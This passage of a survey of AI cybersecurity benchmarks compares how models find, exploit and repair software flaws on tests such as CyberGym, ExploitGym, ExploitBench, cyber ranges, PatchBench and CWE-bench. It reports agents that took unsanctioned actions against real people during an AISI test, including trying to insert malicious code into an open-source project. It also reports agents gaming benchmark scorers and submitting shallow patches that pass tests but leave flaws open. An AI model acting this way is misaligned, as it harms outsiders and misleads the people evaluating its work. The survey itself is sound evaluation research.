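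Language-model judges can make scores too low or too high. Patir and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 307 results, and it recognised 88.5% of the genuine passes. An answer must pass every test to get full marks, so if the errors were independent, a program that defeated six attacks would get full marks only about 48% of the time. The errors probably cluster on particular tasks, which would make the effect smaller, and the judge also passes some insecure code. Patir and colleagues show convincingly that such errors hardly affect the ranking of models, but the absolute scores are much less certain. Farinha found the opposite error in two DualGauge tasks, where the judge passed every security test after reading the code, even though the program never ran.

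Two comparisons show how much these choices can matter. GPT-5 at medium effort had a joint rate of 5.99% in the first version of DualGauge and between 8.0% and 14.8% in the revised version, depending on the programming language. The revised version has 307 tasks, covers 90 types of weakness and uses a different judge. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.9% on the revised Python tasks when Patir and colleagues tested it. It scored 20.3% when Farinha tested it on a random third of those tasks, without his security requirements. This fourfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Farinha used a different judge and told the agent to put its complete program in its final reply. Coding agents normally save their work in files, so that instruction may account for much of the difference.

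Scanner scores are usually higher because the code doesn't have to work. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of SVEN, a method for steering models towards secure code. A scanner rated 71.91% of its answers secure, but only 29.14% both passed the scan and worked. Veracode's scores have the same limitation, since the code only has to compile. Results also depend on which scanner is used. Tessa and colleagues show a program that converts untrusted data into program objects, which can let an attacker run code. One scanner, Bandit, flagged the program, but another, CodeQL, found nothing wrong with it.

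Finally, agents sometimes find the fix in a project's history or recall it from training, because SusVibes tasks come from public projects whose fixes are also public. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* says the company corrected several scores after discovering cheating that its earlier checks had missed. In September 2026, removing memorised solutions lowered Claude Opus 5's joint score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, changing which model came first. These corrections depend on another language model's judgement about whether an agent remembered a fix or worked it out, which is often hard to tell from the code alone.

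New tasks avoid the problem for a while. SecCodeBench-V2 draws on private code, and von Arx and colleagues can generate new scenarios as needed. But both teams have published their benchmarks, so later models may have trained on those tasks too.

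## Tests of vulnerability discovery and exploitation

In an offensive test, the tester supplies flawed software and the model attacks it, whereas in a joint test the model writes a program and the tester attacks it. Offensive tests differ in what the model must do to succeed. In the easiest, it retrieves a hidden flag from a purpose-built puzzle. Progressively harder tests require it to crash a real program, run its own code inside one, or take over a simulated company network. The leading models already do so well on the easier, older tests that those tests no longer help to compare them.

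### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Security workers train and compete on capture-the-flag puzzles, which are small systems with deliberate vulnerabilities. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. A model solves a puzzle by returning the flag, and its score is the share it solves in a single attempt.

Cybench scores rose quickly in 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured 16.7% for DeepSeek R1 (released in January), 35.5% for a revised R1 (May) and 73.5% for GPT-5 (August). In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. The model scored so close to the maximum that Cybench is now essentially saturated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

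The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on its own puzzles at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI also uses short, self-contained tasks like these to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. The horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take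 an expert more than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. AISI has no tasks long enough to find the length at which these models fail. It already limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep scores down, and without that limit it cannot calculate a horizon at all.

A more basic weakness of puzzles as tests is that each one exercises a few skills in isolation. Each puzzle is also designed to have a solution, whereas real software may contain no exploitable vulnerability.

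### Reproducing a known flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the puzzles with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found them by feeding huge numbers of random inputs to the programs. The model receives the source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, usually including its rough location, and has to produce a proof-of-concept input. Human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report.

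A scoring program then runs the input on the versions of the software from before and after the fix, using a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. The input must crash the old version but not the new one. If it crashes both, the model has probably triggered some other flaw, and the attempt doesn't count.

The usual CyberGym score measures how well a model reproduces flaws rather than how well it finds them, because the model starts with a description of the flaw. In a harder setting, the model receives only the code. Two easier settings add information about where the program crashed, and the easiest also includes the fix.

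Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, reproduced 17.9% of the flaws. GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it. Models fine-tuned for ordinary software engineering reproduced 2% or less. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, which may explain their low scores, but it may also be that skill at fixing bugs doesn't carry over to triggering them.

Epoch AI lists a score of 74% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is roughly a fourfold rise in nine months between two Anthropic models. Anthropic supplied the later figure and Wang and colleagues the earlier one, so some of the gain may come from a better harness or a larger budget, but these seem unlikely to account for most of it.

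Epoch AI thinks CyberGym, too, is essentially saturated, even though the best scores are below 100%. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that the model must trigger the flaw described. When any crash counts, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time, so many of the remaining failures may be cases where the model crashed the program in a way the scorer doesn't accept.

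### Turning a flaw into an attack

An ExploitGym case starts where a CyberGym case ends. The model already has an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Of the 898 cases, 520 come from ordinary programs in 161 projects and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The other 185 come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

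In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each model one two-hour attempt per case. OpenAI and Anthropic lifted their safeguards under schemes for approved researchers, and Wang's team switched off the target software's standard defences. An attempt counted as a success only if the model captured a hidden flag and an AI judge concluded that it had used the intended flaw.

Wang and colleagues then repeated every solved case with standard defences turned on. These defences include loading a program at an unpredictable place in memory, and confining V8's data to a "sandbox" so that a flaw there can't easily affect the rest of the browser. The last column below shows their combined results for the three kinds of software.

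| Model | Flags captured | Solved using the intended flaw | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the attacks but widened the relative gap between the two leading models. With the defences on, Mythos Preview still solved 29% of the cases it had solved without them, and GPT-5.5 solved 18%. Most of that difference comes from V8, where Mythos Preview still solved 17 of its 38 cases and GPT-5.5 only three of its 27. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better both without defences (22 cases against 12) and with them (eight against three). The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the defences a little, because a model that solved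 a case once would sometimes fail a second attempt even without defences.

The gap between the leaders also depends on whether the count includes flags captured through a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags this way, often through a more useful flaw that it noticed nearby, and Mythos Preview captured 69. When all flags count, the two models are close. An attacker has no reason to care which flaw worked, but requiring the intended one makes sense for a defender who wants to know how dangerous that flaw is.

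Two smaller differences in treatment were that Mythos Preview received extra instructions and that only a Claude model judged its attempts. When Wang and colleagues compared judges with human experts on 58 attempts, an OpenAI judge agreed with the experts on all of them. The Claude judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 attacks that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, it would have credited Mythos Preview with about five cases too many, not enough to change the ranking.

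Mythos Preview's score of 157 out of 898 looks low partly because many of the flaws can crash a program but can't give an attacker control of it. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators privately estimated that 60% to 70% of the flaws allow code execution with defences off, so Mythos Preview solved roughly 27% of the solvable cases. It kept solving new cases when the researchers extended the time limit to six hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 ended its attempts after 14 minutes on average, often because it had concluded that the flaw was not exploitable.

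By autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. If OpenAI used all 898 cases, the model solved about 380, more than twice as many as Mythos Preview solved in the spring. A longer time limit could explain part of the increase. If the estimate of solvable cases is right, scores can rise by less than the remaining 57.6 percentage points.

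### Measuring how far a model gets

Lee and Brumley (2026) object that a single pass or fail hides where a model gets stuck. *ExploitBench* gives credit for each of 16 steps in an attack, grouped into five stages. The 41 flaws tested all come from V8 and date from 2024 or later. All of V8's normal defences stay on, but the model gets the fix for each flaw, which is a large hint about where to look.

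A scoring program checks each step by running the model's attack against fresh random challenges, so a model gets no credit for claiming success or for reusing an answer that worked by luck. Each model gets three attempts at a flaw, and its result combines everything it achieved in them. An attempt can last up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. For four of the nine models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in May 2026.

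| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gains some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gets beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three models on the right would all have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. The stages show that they could trigger more than half of the flaws, but that the sandbox stopped them. They do not seem to have failed for lack of turns, since many attempts stalled with plenty left. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on most of the flaws where it had gained some control inside, which suggests that it had an ability the public models mostly lacked.

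The harness affected the results somewhat. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw. When Lee and Brumley had their harness prompt the models to keep going and submit partial work, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only eight, down from 16. Connection failures ended many of Gemini's attempts early, so the prompts may not fully explain its drop.

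Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time because a time limit penalises models whose providers respond slowly. They point to ExploitGym, where the average number of calls to the model varied eightfold under the same two-hour limit. But much of that variation came from Claude Opus 4.7 giving up early. The fastest model made about two and a half times as many calls per minute as the slowest. GPT-5.5 made almost twice as many calls per minute as Mythos Preview, so the time limit may have understated the gap between them.

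Each attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204. It made three attempts on each of the 41 flaws, so the total cost was roughly $1,400 for each flaw on which it managed to run its own code. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

ExploitBench was a useful test of the best models for only a few months. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% by autumn. OpenAI responded by rebuilding the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the same model scored 39.0% on that version.

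Memory of public write-ups of the older flaws may well explain part of the drop, but not necessarily all of it. Lee and Brumley's set consists of flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected were exploitable, whereas a set built from whatever turned up in three months could contain some that nobody can exploit. V8's defences may also have improved in the meantime. Testing an older model on both sets would help to separate these explanations.

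### Simulated company networks

An intruder in a real company's network usually has to move through many machines, so a single exploit is only part of an attack. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where exploiting one weakness leads to the next. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI records how many steps it completes and how often it finishes them all.

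"The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial control systems, in three of ten. Both versions had the same public name, so a test result can go out of date without a new model launch.

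AISI's next ranges were harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planned attack route. With safeguards off, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, never solved it.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and took as little as 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated $50 in computing. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The error makes it hard to tell exactly how capable the model is, but seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between never succeeding and always succeeding.

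### Discovery and exploitation as separate abilities

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In June 2026, Epoch AI examined the two claims separately and found much better evidence for the leap in exploitation.

Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 tests into one index of exploitation ability. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored two to three months ahead. Sceptics had objected that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests. Epoch AI attributes this partly to results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests on which scores were so close to the maximum that no model could lead by much. The difference between the two models is visible on newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where scores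 are further from the maximum.

The best models had saturated every public test of finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI could find, so it relied on reports of flaws in live software. These reports rose sharply in the spring of 2026 at organisations with access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

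That conclusion fits the evidence, and it also makes discovery and exploitation harder to separate. A model that can write a working exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, so Mythos Preview may be more useful for discovery because it is better at exploitation. A developer who removed a model's ability to write exploits could make its discoveries less reliable, even if it noticed just as much suspicious code.

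### Kimi K3 and the gap to open models

Measuring an open-weight model's abilities is especially important because anyone can download and run it. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this area.

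On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models exploited an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run their own code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. The gap was smaller on The Last Ones, a network test, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the test in one of ten attempts.

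Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network. The institutes had to disable the US models' safeguards to obtain their scores, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. For somebody without special access, the US models' practical lead may therefore be much smaller than the difference in scores, or Kimi K3 may even be ahead.

Wang and colleagues also ran ExploitGym with OpenAI's standard filters turned back on. The filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The researchers used their ordinary instructions and did not try to get round the filters, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would stop a determined attacker.

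The joint assessment was preliminary. Kimi K3's overall rating came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' ratings drew on more tests. A later AISI evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that Moonshot's next model, whose weights have been public since November, performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither completed the hardest range. The result suggests that open-weight models have kept advancing and still trail by roughly the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards.

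### How much the scores can show

The tests built on real software use flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. A model may have read about these flaws in training, but the evidence for this is mixed. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues compared older flaws with more recent ones and found no strong effect. Complete exploits for the ExploitGym cases are mostly not public, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The drop on the rebuilt ExploitBench is more worrying, for the reasons given above. Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that the model could have found the flaws without being told about them.

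AISI's older ranges have no defenders to notice an intrusion, disconnect a machine or change a password, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI cautions that success on The Last Ones shows that a model can attack small, weakly protected networks once it is inside.

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on its individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other attack skills, test ranges without defenders will overstate their progress against well-run companies. Irregular still judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though it did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

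Other features of the tests lower scores. ExploitGym allows one attempt and two hours, and AISI found that models on its ranges were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A well-funded attacker could spend more and try again. Vague descriptions in CyberGym and impossible cases in ExploitGym also lower scores. They distort comparisons most among the best models, because those models have few other failures.

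A model can also raise its score without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten popular tests of agents in software engineering, web browsing and other computer work, and obtained near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. None was specifically a hacking test, but the problem is likely to be at least as serious in hacking tests, because a model that is good at breaking into systems may also be good at breaking into the scoring system. Lee and Brumley blocked two kinds of cheating that appeared in early versions of ExploitBench, and they keep the scoring files where the model can't change them.

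Testers also have to protect outsiders from the agents they test. In July 2026, agents with open internet access and disabled misuse filters took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. These included an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project, whose maintainer refused it. The agents had used access that AISI gave them rather than breaking out of their test environment, so AISI restricted that access and introduced live monitoring before it resumed most of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

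## Tests of finding and repairing vulnerabilities

Repairs are harder to check than attacks. Repair tests differ in how thoroughly they check each repair and in how much information about the flaw the model gets beforehand.

### How a patch can pass a test and still be wrong

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a second component runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments (the values passed to the function), the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. One condition in the compiler contained a wrong number, so the compiler sometimes failed to do this, and the second component then read memory it should not have. The developers corrected the condition. An AI agent instead added a check where the program had crashed.

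The agent's patch stopped the reported crash, so it passed a test that only replayed the crashing input. But other functions that read arguments the same way were still vulnerable. And if the first argument was a list, the new check didn't catch it, and the program silently used the wrong values.

Patches like this are common. Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, each with an input that crashes the program. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but fully solved only 45.3%. For the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%. To count as fully solved, the patched program must run without crashing on a set of harmless inputs and a set of related inputs, typically several dozen, that crash the unpatched program. It must also pass the project's own tests and give the same output on the harmless inputs as a version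 that the researchers repaired by hand.

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the stricter test, and 41 of them were incomplete local checks like the one in mruby. Other patches removed features. In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, one agent prevented a memory error by deleting the whole block of code that reads details of encrypted connections. The stricter test also misses some bad patches. Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed it and found that about 7% left part of the underlying flaw in place.

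The 59.2% probably understates how well agents repair ordinary flaws. PatchBench includes only flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent can't find the cause just by reading the report. In SEC-bench, an older benchmark, fewer than a third of the tasks were like this.

Ways of scoring patches that take less work are even less reliable. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried comparing each patch with the developers' own fix, but a patch can resemble that fix and still leave the flaw open, and a correct patch can look different. They also tried using a language model as a judge, but it often missed syntax errors and was misled by superficial similarity. Developers' fixes aren't always correct either. While testing agents on CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found 17 inadequate fixes when the agents' inputs still crashed the supposedly repaired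 programs.

### CWE-bench

CWE-bench, published in November 2026, tests whether an agent can both find and repair flaws. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inject new vulnerabilities into real open-source repositories. The agent receives the repository and a description of the system and its threat model, but it is not told the type of flaw, its location or how many places need fixing. It has one hour and no internet access.

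Each attempt receives a score R:

R = S × F

S is 1 if the exploits for the injected flaws fail, and F is 1 if the repository's functional tests still pass. Each is otherwise 0, and R is 1 only if both are 1. On the file server, disabling downloads would block the exploits but score zero because the functional tests would fail. Leaving one handler open to an exploit would also score zero, even though the functional tests would pass.

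Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues accept a task only if the unmodified repository fails the task's checks and their own reference patch passes them. Each repository once had a flaw on the CVE list, and the checks must also reject that flaw's published fix, which a model might remember. Panels of AI judges and human reviewers helped find checks that were too strict or too lenient, but only the finished checks determine the score.

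The benchmark has 250 tasks covering 185 CWE types and eight programming languages. The researchers published 100 tasks and held out the other 150, so that later models cannot train on the solutions. They tested 11 agents, with four attempts per task. The table shows seven of the agents.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1 | 79.2 | $1.85 |
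| Muse Wonder | 66.1 | 78.8 | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0 | 77.2 | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2 | 72.8 | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6 | 73.6 | $0.04 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3 | 64.0 | $0.96 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0 | 63.6 | $0.58 |

The top four models are too close to rank with confidence, and Gemini 4 Argon led on the public tasks. The models also solve different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 at least once, while the top three together solved 226.

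DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the most striking result because of its low price. Four attempts at a task cost about 16 cents, and at least one of the four succeeded on 73.6% of the tasks. The single-attempt success rate of 57.6% is a better guide to ordinary use, because a defender has no easy way to tell which of four patches is right. A single attempt costs about four cents, which is cheap enough to run one after every change to a program, provided that somebody reviews the patches.

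The hardest group of weaknesses was trust boundaries and request handling, which concerns the requests and data sources a program should trust. The best agent solved 58.3% of these tasks and the average agent 44.7%. Authentication and sessions came next, at 59.8% and 46.5%. These two groups contain only 18 and 23 tasks, so their order means little. Cryptography was among the easiest, with a top score of 79.5%. Veracode's scans showed a similar split between cryptography and untrusted input, possibly for the same reason.

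An attempt counts as a failure if the model's provider refuses the request, for example because a safety filter blocks it. This makes sense for a customer choosing a product, but the score can understate what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks on all four attempts, more than any other agent, and failed 68 on all four. A filter that blocked the same tasks every time would contribute to this pattern, but so would consistent behavior by the model itself. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have released the records of all 4,400 attempts on the public tasks, so anyone could count the refusals.

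CWE-bench is easier than a real audit in two ways. Every repository contains a flaw, so an agent never has to conclude that the software has none. The benchmark also doesn't penalize needless changes if the tests still pass, so an agent can add checks wherever it suspects a problem, whereas in a real audit a maintainer would have to read them all.

### Benchmarks that give more help or cover less

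PatchEval draws on 1,000 past vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, and has security and functional tests for 230 of them. The model receives a description of the flaw. The best system that Wei and colleagues tested repaired 53 of the 230, or 23.0%. These were 2025 models, so the score is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests each agent on 920 past memory errors in C and C++ programs, in two settings. In the patch-only setting, the agent receives a crashing input and the crash report. In the end-to-end setting, it receives only the code and has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 87.1% of the patch-only tasks and 65.9% of the end-to-end ones. An agent can succeed in the end-to-end setting by repairing any flaw, and GPT-5.4's successful patch also stopped the crash from the original flaw on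 only 22.2% of the tasks.

Once GPT-5.4 had triggered a flaw, it produced an acceptable patch 97% of the time, so finding flaws was the main obstacle. But to count as acceptable, a patch only had to stop a single crashing input and pass the project's tests. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patches are shallow, and PatchBench suggests that a stricter test would reject many of them.

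According to the comparison by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, ZeroDayBench injects flaws into real software and tests agents with five different amounts of information. This is a good way to measure how much each hint helps. But the benchmark has only 22 tasks, so each one counts for about 4.5 percentage points of the score, which is too coarse to separate models of similar ability.

| Test | Tasks | Languages | What the agent is told | Best score (%) |
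|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval | 230 | Go, JavaScript, Python | Description of the flaw | 23.0 |
| CyberGym-E2E, patch-only | 920 | C, C++ | Crashing input and report | 87.1 |
| CyberGym-E2E, end-to-end | 920 | C, C++ | Nothing about the flaw | 65.9 |
| PatchBench | 213 | C, C++ | Crashing input and report | 59.2 |
| CWE-bench | 250 | Eight languages | Threat model | 67.1 |

Giving agents more help does not reliably raise their scores. PatchBench gives agents the same information as the patch-only setting of CyberGym-E2E, and its best agent uses a newer model, yet its top score is 28 points lower. Harder flaws and stricter checks must explain the difference.

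Models could also score higher on past flaws by remembering the published fixes. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' own, which they treat as a sign of memorisation. Some resemblance is likely even without memorisation, because many fixes are short (half of those in CyberGym-E2E change seven lines or fewer) and two competent programmers may well write the same one. Shi and colleagues compared each model's scores on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on the older flaws and 18.8% on the newer ones. GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% and 13.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Memory probably helps with some tasks, but there is no good evidence that it explains most of the scores.

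### Attack and defence on the same flaws

Attack and repair scores are hard to compare when the tasks differ, so *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 40 flaws for both. The flaws come from 25 real systems whose owners had paid rewards, called bug bounties, of $10 to $30,485. One flaw, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let a user delete another organisation's projects.

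For detection, the agent has to find a flaw without help and demonstrate it with an exploit. For exploitation, it receives the report that earned the reward. For repair, it receives details of the flaw and has to change the code so that a prepared exploit fails and the system's tests still pass. Adding one condition to a database command was enough to repair a flaw in Lunary.

Each agent had up to three attempts per task. The last two columns give the total rewards for the flaws each agent detected and for those it repaired. Exploitation has no dollar value in this scheme. The first three agents are commercial coding tools, and the other five use the researchers' own harness.

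| Agent | Detected (%) | Exploited (%) | Repaired (%) | Detection rewards | Repair rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | $3,720 | $14,152 |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0 | 32.5 | 90.0 | $2,400 | $14,422 |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 57.5 | 87.5 | $1,350 | $13,862 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 | $1,025 | $11,285 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 | $0 | $4,420 |
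| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 50.0 | $125 | $4,318 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 | $1,080 | $3,832 |
| o3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 | $0 | $3,216 |

The commercial tools did far better at repair than at exploitation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the tools have special features for editing code. The results for o3 support this, since it repaired 90% of the flaws when run in Codex but only 35% in the researchers' harness. Refusals may also have widened the gap. Codex refused 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, while the other agents almost never refused, and refusals seem more likely on attacks than on repairs. Each repair was also tested against only one exploit, and PatchBench shows that such tests overstate success. The results therefore don't establish that these agents were better at defence than at attack.

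A few large rewards dominate the dollar totals. In the researchers' harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 24 flaws and GPT-4.1 repaired 20, but the flaws Claude repaired were worth two and a half times as much. The totals are more useful for measuring the effect of a hint. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents which type of weakness to look for, the combined value of the flaws the agents detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

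### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a two-year competition for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. Seven of 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, on real C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. A patch could earn six points, while proof of a flaw could earn only two, because a patch saves developers more work.

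According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. In the final, they also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects.

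DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report or a set of linked findings, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes on 63 planted flaws, so many must be repeats. One team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the total by the 43 repaired flaws gives about $8,300 per repair, but that includes overlapping work by seven teams, so a single system would presumably cost less per repair.

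The final ranking is weak evidence of how capable the underlying AI models were. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points and the runner-up scored 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have crashed two of the leading systems.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the flaws were to find and repair. Fuzzing, the random-input method that OSS-Fuzz uses, found 34 of the 63 without any language model. Claude Code, given proof of each flaw, correctly repaired 33. But when experts read its patches that had passed every automatic check, they found that 38% were wrong. For the top two teams, 16% and 21% of submitted patches were wrong.

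General coding agents have since caught up. On PatchBench, Codex solved 59.2% of the tasks, while Team Atlanta's system solved 48.4% despite having a larger budget and equally recent models. Shen and colleagues think that the system's fixed procedures, designed to compensate for weaker models, now hinder it.

### Whether the same models lead in attack and defence

BountyBench allows the fairest comparison, because five models worked in the same harness on the same flaws. The models ranked similarly in exploitation and repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both, GPT-4.1 second or joint second, and o3 last or joint last. DeepSeek-R1 was joint last in exploitation and joint second in repair, but it repaired only two more flaws than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came fourth. The commercial tools can't be ranked on repair, because their scores differ by only one flaw.

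CyberGym-E2E compares repair with discovery rather than with exploitation. In its first round, GPT-5.2-Codex triggered flaws most often, on 30.2% of the tasks, but had the lowest patch-only score, at 58.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest patch-only score, 82.3%, but triggered flaws on only 24.9% of the tasks. The $10 limit on each attempt explains part of this difference. More than half of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts reached the limit, and without it the model's end-to-end score rose from 19.2% to 34.1%. The limit does not obviously explain why GPT-5.2-Codex was so weak at repair, so discovery and repair are probably partly separate skills. In the second round, GPT-5.4 led on both under the same limit.

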